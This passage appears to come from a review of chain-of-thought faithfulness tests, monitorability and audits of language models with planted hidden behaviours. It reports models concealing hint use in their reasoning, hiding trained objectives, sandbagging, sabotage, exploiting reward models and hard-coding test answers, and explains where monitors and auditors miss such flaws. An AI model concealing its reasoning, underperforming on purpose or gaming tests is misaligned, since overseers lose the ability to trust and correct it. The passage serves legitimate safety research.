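The letter model looks less faithful than the content model before the correction and much more faithful after it, although the letter model's score doesn't change. The reversal comes entirely from a rise in the content model's score, because the correction divides by a share, which can never make a score smaller.

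This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the high scores of less capable models become low. The most likely explanation is that they become low relative to those of capable models. A model that ignores the content of the options chooses the same letter about as often when it writes reasoning as when the options are shuffled. Its corrected score is therefore about 1, whether it always picks "A" or picks at random. This flattens the V shape in the Pythia models' scores and leaves them near the bottom of a scale on which a model that follows the content can reach 4.

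The appendix tables fit this account. They list only uncorrected scores, but for two arrangements of the options. In one, the options have the same order with and without reasoning. In the other, the order differs, and an answer counts as unchanged if its content is the same. These are the scores for the harder school science questions:

| Model | Same order | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO, 70 million weights | 99.8% | 23.0% |
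| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 76.8% | 75.2% |

With different orders, the small model's score drops to about the level of chance, while the large model's hardly changes. The small model must be following letters, so its letter repetition and corrected score should both be close to 1. The large model follows content, so its letter repetition should be near 0.25 and its corrected score about 3. A plot in the appendix confirms that letter repetition falls as models grow.

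Across models and question sets, the R² between unfaithfulness and accuracy was 0.025 before the correction and 0.740 after it. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model automatically reasons less faithfully, and they advise against using changed answers to measure faithfulness at all. Their advice is sound, but the jump to 0.740 overstates the discovery, because the correction itself partly ties the measure to accuracy. Accurate models choose answers by content, so the correction divides their scores by about 0.25, while it divides the score of a model that sticks to the same letter by nearly 1. The version with different option orders has an even higher R², 0.862, without any division, but part of that correlation is also built in, since two correct answers always match.

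### Planting a hint

Another kind of test creates cases in which researchers know one thing that influenced the answer. It usually goes as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for example a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
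4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). It tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they respond, by giving them hints and checking whether they acknowledged using them. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong, according to Anthropic, where much of the team worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For potentially harmful prompts, the rates were 20% and 29%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

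The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to tasks that require written reasoning, because their questions didn't.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights. The models answered questions with six types of hint. Of the 498 questions, 300 came from exams in many subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints about their own earlier answer (35.5%) and about someone else's opinion (53.9%), although Young had expected the lowest rates for answers hidden in a question's metadata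 or in grading code.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in the 2025 study. The two studies used different prompts, model versions and ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement, so the gap doesn't show that the model improved.

A reasoning model writes a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers, so someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young takes this gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most things.

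*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without a hint by looking for inconsistent behaviour, such as giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, something other than the stated facts must have influenced at least one answer. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

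### One set of texts, three acknowledgement rates

Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is less simple than it sounds. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took the 10,276 cases in which the 12 models had switched to the hinted answer and classified the same texts in three ways:

- **Pattern matching** searches for 38 kinds of phrase, such as a reference to what the professor suggested. It found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases.
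- **A pipeline** starts with the same patterns and passes the remaining texts to three language models, which decide by majority vote. Its rate was 82.6%.
- **A single judge**, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the text treats the hint as a reason for the answer. Its rate was 69.7%.

The highest and lowest rates are 12.9 points apart, and most of that difference comes from two types of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
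|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer obtained unethically | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Answer in grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

(The table leaves out pattern matching because the paper's figures for it by hint type average about 82%, which doesn't agree with the overall 74.4%.)

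For hints about someone's opinion, the pipeline found an acknowledgement of the hint in 883 texts where Claude Sonnet 4 found none. The reverse happened only twice. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance agreement. In a typical disputed text, the model being tested mentions that the professor suggested B, works through some chemistry, and says that this also leads to B. The pipeline counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the chemistry is presented as the reason for the answer.

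Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to fidelity. Every text in the sample comes from a case where the model switched to the hinted answer. If the hint caused the switch, a text that explains the answer by the chemistry is wrong about the reason, even if it mentions the professor. The stricter judge can still be wrong about individual texts, and the study has no human labels to check it against.

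The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

Qwen3.5-27B also switched to the hinted answer most often, 1,308 times compared with 554 for the model that switched least. All the hints in this study pointed to wrong answers, so the model that the pipeline ranked highest for fidelity was also the one that hints misled most often. The acknowledgement rate doesn't measure how often hints mislead a model, because it leaves out every case in which the model ignored the hint.

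### Faithful reasoning that omits the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many parts, so any short text omits most of it. A chain of thought could leave out the hint and still describe other steps correctly.

One study first reproduced the usual result, finding that in three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. The study then applied other tests to the same texts.

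The filler-token test replaces the chain of thought with dots and checks whether the answer changes. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. In another test, introduced by Tutek and colleagues in 2025, researchers train the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then check whether the answer it gives without any written reasoning changes. If unlearning any one step changes the answer, the whole chain of thought counts as faithful. By this standard, at least half of the chains of thought that the researchers could test from Llama 3.2 3B were faithful. The standard is lenient, since all the other steps could be irrelevant.

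Their third piece of evidence comes from repeated sampling. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept the n responses that followed the hint, and counted the c of those that mentioned it. Then they computed

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c silent responses) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n)

averaged over questions. This is the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For the professor's opinion, it reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 in Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 in the other two small models. For hints in metadata or in black squares that mark the suggested answer, it hardly rose in any of the three.

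Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete, not unfaithful. The rise is weak evidence for this. If 40 responses follow the hint and 4 of them mention it, the score is 0.10 for one response and 0.88 for sixteen, although 90% of the responses don't mention the hint. They reply that if mentions occurred at random, the curves for all hints should rise in a similar way. But a hint that a model almost never mentions gives a flat curve whether or not mentions are random. The measure resembles an agent's chance of solving a task at least once in several tries, so it is of little use to someone who reads only one response.

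Their mediation analysis is more informative. It separates two ways in which a hint can affect an answer, directly or through the text that the model writes under its influence:

direct effect = P(hinted answer, given hint and old reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and new reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and old reasoning)

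The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint, 0.35 when the researcher adds only the hint, and 0.40 when they swap only the reasoning. The hint's direct effect is then 0.25, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.30.

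The indirect effect of the professor's opinion differed significantly from zero for every combination of three small models and three sets of questions, so the silent texts do influence the answer. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, so the new reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

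But a text can influence an answer without accurately explaining it. If a model writes a one-sided case for B because of the hint, the text will make B more likely but won't show why the model argued for it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. Still, the hint changed the answer, so this is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know why the model chose it.

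Their judge for detecting mentions of the hint was also poor. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it caught only 31% of all the texts that did. The researchers repeated the filler and unlearning tests on texts with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

### Training a model to pass one test

If these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method called FaithMATE. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model either to imitate the best-scoring one or to prefer it to the worst-scoring one.

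They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, two sets of questions and six measures. Four of the measures are Lanham's alterations, scored by how much they change the probability of the original answer. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the words of the question that influence the answer with those that influence the reasoning. The sixth is the unlearning test, scored by the share of steps that change the answer when unlearned. They left out hint tests because, as Young had found, the results depend so much on how researchers identify an acknowledgement.

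| Training on | Tested on | Scores that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of Lanham's tests | Lanham's other three | 96 of 144 |
| One of Lanham's tests | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Lanham's four and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

Gains on one of Lanham's tests carry over to the others only moderately well, since a score that moved up or down at random would improve about half the time. Training on unlearning transfers more reliably, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more general target. However, the gains were small. On scales that run from 0 or −1 to 1, training on pairs of texts raised scores by an average of 0.020, and training by imitation raised them by an average of 0.013.

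The mistake and paraphrasing tests seem to conflict. Training a model to react to added mistakes worsened its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This may be because the mistake test rewards answers that change when the text changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards answers that stay the same. Combining two separately trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B produced much larger gains on the tests that reward change. On elementary science questions, one combination raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score, for which zero is best, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

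Accuracy rose by about 6 to 8 points on the elementary science questions and stayed almost the same on the logic questions. Better fidelity scores therefore came with greater reliability only on the science questions.

Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the six measures is valid. Agreement among the measures would be weak evidence of validity, because training changes the model as well as its explanations. If training made a model depend more on whatever text precedes its answer, the model would do better on three of Lanham's tests, even if its reasoning didn't describe its other computations any more accurately.

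### Monitorability

Developers often want a chain of thought for the narrower purpose of noticing when a model is about to do something harmful. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect or predict misconduct by reading the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2025)* distinguishes this from faithfulness and scores two conditions for monitoring. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer needed.

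Written reasoning can be good enough for monitoring even when it is incomplete as an explanation. If a company tells an agent to fix a program and the agent writes that it will delete the failing tests instead, a reader can stop it, even if the text leaves out most of what led to that plan. But a text that lists every influence on a multiple-choice answer might give a reader no information about how the model would behave with access to a company's files.

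The 25% acknowledgement rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore doesn't estimate how often a monitor would catch misconduct. A model can choose between four options without writing anything down, but a long task may require it to write out intermediate steps, which makes a plan with many steps more likely to appear in the text. Chen and colleagues still think monitoring is unlikely to catch rare and catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least where the task doesn't need written reasoning. They think it may help developers notice other unwanted behaviour.

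This usefulness may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* warns that the usefulness of written reasoning could depend on how developers train models today, and that rewarding the reasoning itself could make it a less faithful record of how models reach decisions. Model size may also matter. Lanham and colleagues found that on most sets of questions, their largest model reached the same answer without the written reasoning more often than a mid-sized one did. Coverage measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of coverage in its successor.

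## Searching models with planted flaws

A developer who reads an agent's chain of thought to catch misconduct cares mainly about whether the text helps. Researchers can judge any explanation by the same standard. They plant a flaw in a model, give the model and its explanations to people or AI agents, and count how often these investigators find the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can mark every verdict as right or wrong.

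### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this test on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network, like the tag reader, relies on a hospital tag.

A spurious signal predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. The study used a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, which is hard to see. The researchers added one of these to the training images of a single category, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. Then they checked whether each network had learned the shortcut:

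spurious score = images that move to the planted category once the signal is added ÷ images tested

The test used only images that lacked the signal and that the network had put in another category. A network counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and category.

The study covered three kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps** came from four methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation.
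- **Concept scores** came from a method called TCAV. The user collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and TCAV measures how strongly a category's score responds to that concept.
- **Rankings of training images** estimate which training examples most influenced the network's handling of a given image.

For heatmaps, the researchers used a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

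| Heatmap method | Flawed network's map matches the tag | Clean network's map matches the tag | Flawed and clean networks' maps match on untagged images | Flawed network's map matches the blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

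The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the network didn't. On dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for clean networks (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at marking a tag the network used, but also gave the most false alarms. This fits its results on networks with random weights, since a method that traces outlines will mark a sharp-edged tag for almost any network. None of the methods marked the blur reliably.

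The fourth column represents the case where an engineer has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the flaw. But three of the methods show weak similarity on their own scale, so the flawed network's maps did look different. The table doesn't compare two clean networks, which would show how much maps vary without the flaw. The conclusion is still plausible, because an engineer with one network has no clean copy to compare it with, and an odd-looking map of a hand wouldn't point to a missing tag.

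*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown, and takes the more favourable view that some may be effective.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

The other two kinds of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a flaw. It failed to detect the blur even when they tested for it by name. The rankings of training images exposed a shortcut only if the user started from an image that contained it and then noticed that the top-ranked images contained it too. A standard quality score for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the correct category, even rose for flawed networks.

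Software can suggest concepts by cutting images into segments. In an experiment with one such method, the segments isolated the tag in only 25% of images, and the method did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (would definitely not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). They told some participants about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

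| Explanation | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Flawed, not told | Flawed, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. TCAV had an advantage here because it can score the tag only after someone names the tag as a concept.

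"Ineffective" is a slightly harsh summary of the other results. Among people who hadn't been told, those with SmoothGrad rated the flawed network a point lower than the clean one, while those without explanations gave both a 4. The heatmaps raised some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the flawed network. The training images lowered the ratings of both networks equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

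### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers have since applied the method to language models in auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of people audit a model that exploited faults in reward models and hid its reason for doing so. Reward models are automatic judges that developers use to score answers during training. If one wrongly favours answers that recommend a film, a model can raise its score by recommending films everywhere. Three of the four teams discovered the audited model's objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

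People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success. In one audit, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by chatting with the model. The developers tuned the agents on the same model they tested them on, so success rates may be lower on other models.

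Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B. They questioned it in several ways without uncovering the objective, then used a sparse autoencoder to list the 20 most active features at one point in the model's conversations. One of these features was active when the model recommended films, quoted country populations or added needless decimal places, and also on the training documents that described these habits, so it seemed to connect the habits.

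It's unclear whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance. In the original Llama model, it was active mainly on technical text such as chemistry terms, and the researchers who picked it out already knew what they were looking for. They didn't run an audit and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped one.

### 56 models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench tests many flaws and tools under the same conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is constant flattery, while others appear only in certain conversations, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model, either weakly or strongly, not to admit its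 behaviour.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and most versions of the test add one more tool. At the end it submits ten guesses, which another language model compares with the planted behaviour:

success rate = audits with at least one correct guess ÷ all audits

Each tool had 16 audits per model, or 896 in total.

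| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. On its own, the agent did no better with these techniques than with chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%). It improved only when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

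Five other tools use the model's internal activity. They include sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and honesty steering adds a pattern associated with honest answers.

These five tools helped only with the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They changed it by only about a point on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups with the stronger training. Because the four groups are the same size, the interpretability tools made almost no difference overall.

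However, honesty steering lowers that average enough to hide a small benefit from the other four tools. If honesty steering scored 22.3%, the others must have averaged 38% or 39%, about three points better than chat alone.

For some flaws, a single tool made a large difference. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But no interpretability tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper found that flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it. When the model wrote messages as a user, that user often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated Anthropic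 employees.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

A tool can provide good evidence without improving an audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured how informative each tool was without the agent. In one test, they gave a language model a batch of the tool's output and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent.

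Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits where that tool was available. Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas from them. Honesty steering often made models falsely admit to misconduct, and the agent then followed those leads.

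The agent also struggled to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

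A judge who knows the planted behaviour would see the connection immediately. It is much easier to recognise evidence for a flaw one has in mind than to think of the flaw. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference between known and unknown shortcuts. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may narrow with more capable agents.

### Audits that include sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and the agent is not penalized for wrong guesses. An agent could score well by suspecting every model of every flaw, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often it raises false alarms.

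In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors two flawed models and three sound ones. The auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one flawed model and labelled all three sound ones as flawed. When they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model flawed.

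Methods that used the models' internal activity showed more promise than reading their answers, but they also raised false alarms. Further training on a single correct example restored the full abilities of both flawed models. The same training sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had a planted flaw. Taylor and colleagues note that a test with one team and a handful of models can't establish detection rates.

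Auditors did much better in an easier case. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two sound models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports. One researcher then had two hours to study the reports and classified all five models correctly.

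The agent's overall reports and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher, working from the same evidence, found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

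### Usefulness and fidelity

These tests measure usefulness to an auditor. *Would this change your answer?* expresses this as uplift:

uplift = success with the tool − success without it

Fidelity affects uplift, but an explanation can have either without the other. A heatmap might mark the corners of every X-ray, whatever the network computes. A doctor who saw it might cover up the tag in the corner and discover that the tag reader depends on it. The heatmap would then have led the doctor to the right verdict, even though it contains no information about the network. If the doctor skipped the check, the same heatmap would lead them to wrongly reject the lung reader. The reverse happened with the model that cheated on programming problems, where relevant evidence from inside the model didn't lead the agent to the flaw.

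Uplift also depends on the flaw and on how the researchers planted it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. It recovered racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. When the agent could only question the models, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, although every group had the same 14 behaviours.

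Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also states that it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

For the same reason, a search that finds nothing doesn't certify a model. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and an audit finds 58% of such flaws, like the best tool in AuditBench, with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is

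(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

The audit has cut the risk by about half. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, it would cut the risk only from 10% to 8%.

Repeating the audit would help less than these figures suggest, because an agent that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but on one model it found the bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

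### How people use explanations

Most people who see an explanation have to decide whether to accept a single answer, rather than audit a model. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel from eight options. Each participant solved ten puzzles with help from an AI that was right on six of them. One group also saw a written explanation of the AI's answer, and another saw the probability the AI gave each option.

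The main measure was

error recovery = wrong AI answers that the person replaced with the correct one ÷ all wrong AI answers

Recovery was 16.2% with written explanations (about 13 of 80 wrong answers) and 37.5% with probabilities (about 30 of 80). Each group had 20 people. A test across all four kinds of AI support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), though the difference between these two looks large.

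The measure also counts it as a failure when someone rightly rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong option, and people working without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised network. The researchers chose puzzles separately for each system so that both would be right 60% of the time. The two groups therefore saw different puzzles, and some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty between the puzzles.

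People with explanations also accepted more of the AI's correct answers, 84.2% compared with 75.8%. This made up for much of the difference, so overall accuracy was about 57% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities. A simple rule did better than either group, with 69.5% accuracy. It took the AI's answer if the AI's top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart and otherwise kept the person's own answer.

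In a smaller study of similar puzzles, 27 people answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a text or heatmap explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed average confidence. The explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale of 1 to 5 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

Cohen and colleagues found the opposite on questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They used ChatGPT-5 for these questions and again arranged for it to answer six out of ten correctly.

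| Support on LSAT questions | Correct AI answers accepted | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. The paper also reports a significant difference in recovery, but it gives identical test statistics for both measures, so one may be a copying error.

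The probabilities may have done worse here partly because the model was poorly calibrated and often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The explanations also had an advantage they lacked in the visual puzzles, because a reader can check a verbal argument against a verbal question. The researchers had asked the model for a sentence or two on every option, including those it rejected. A good argument about the question can help someone find the right answer even if the model reached its own answer in a different way.
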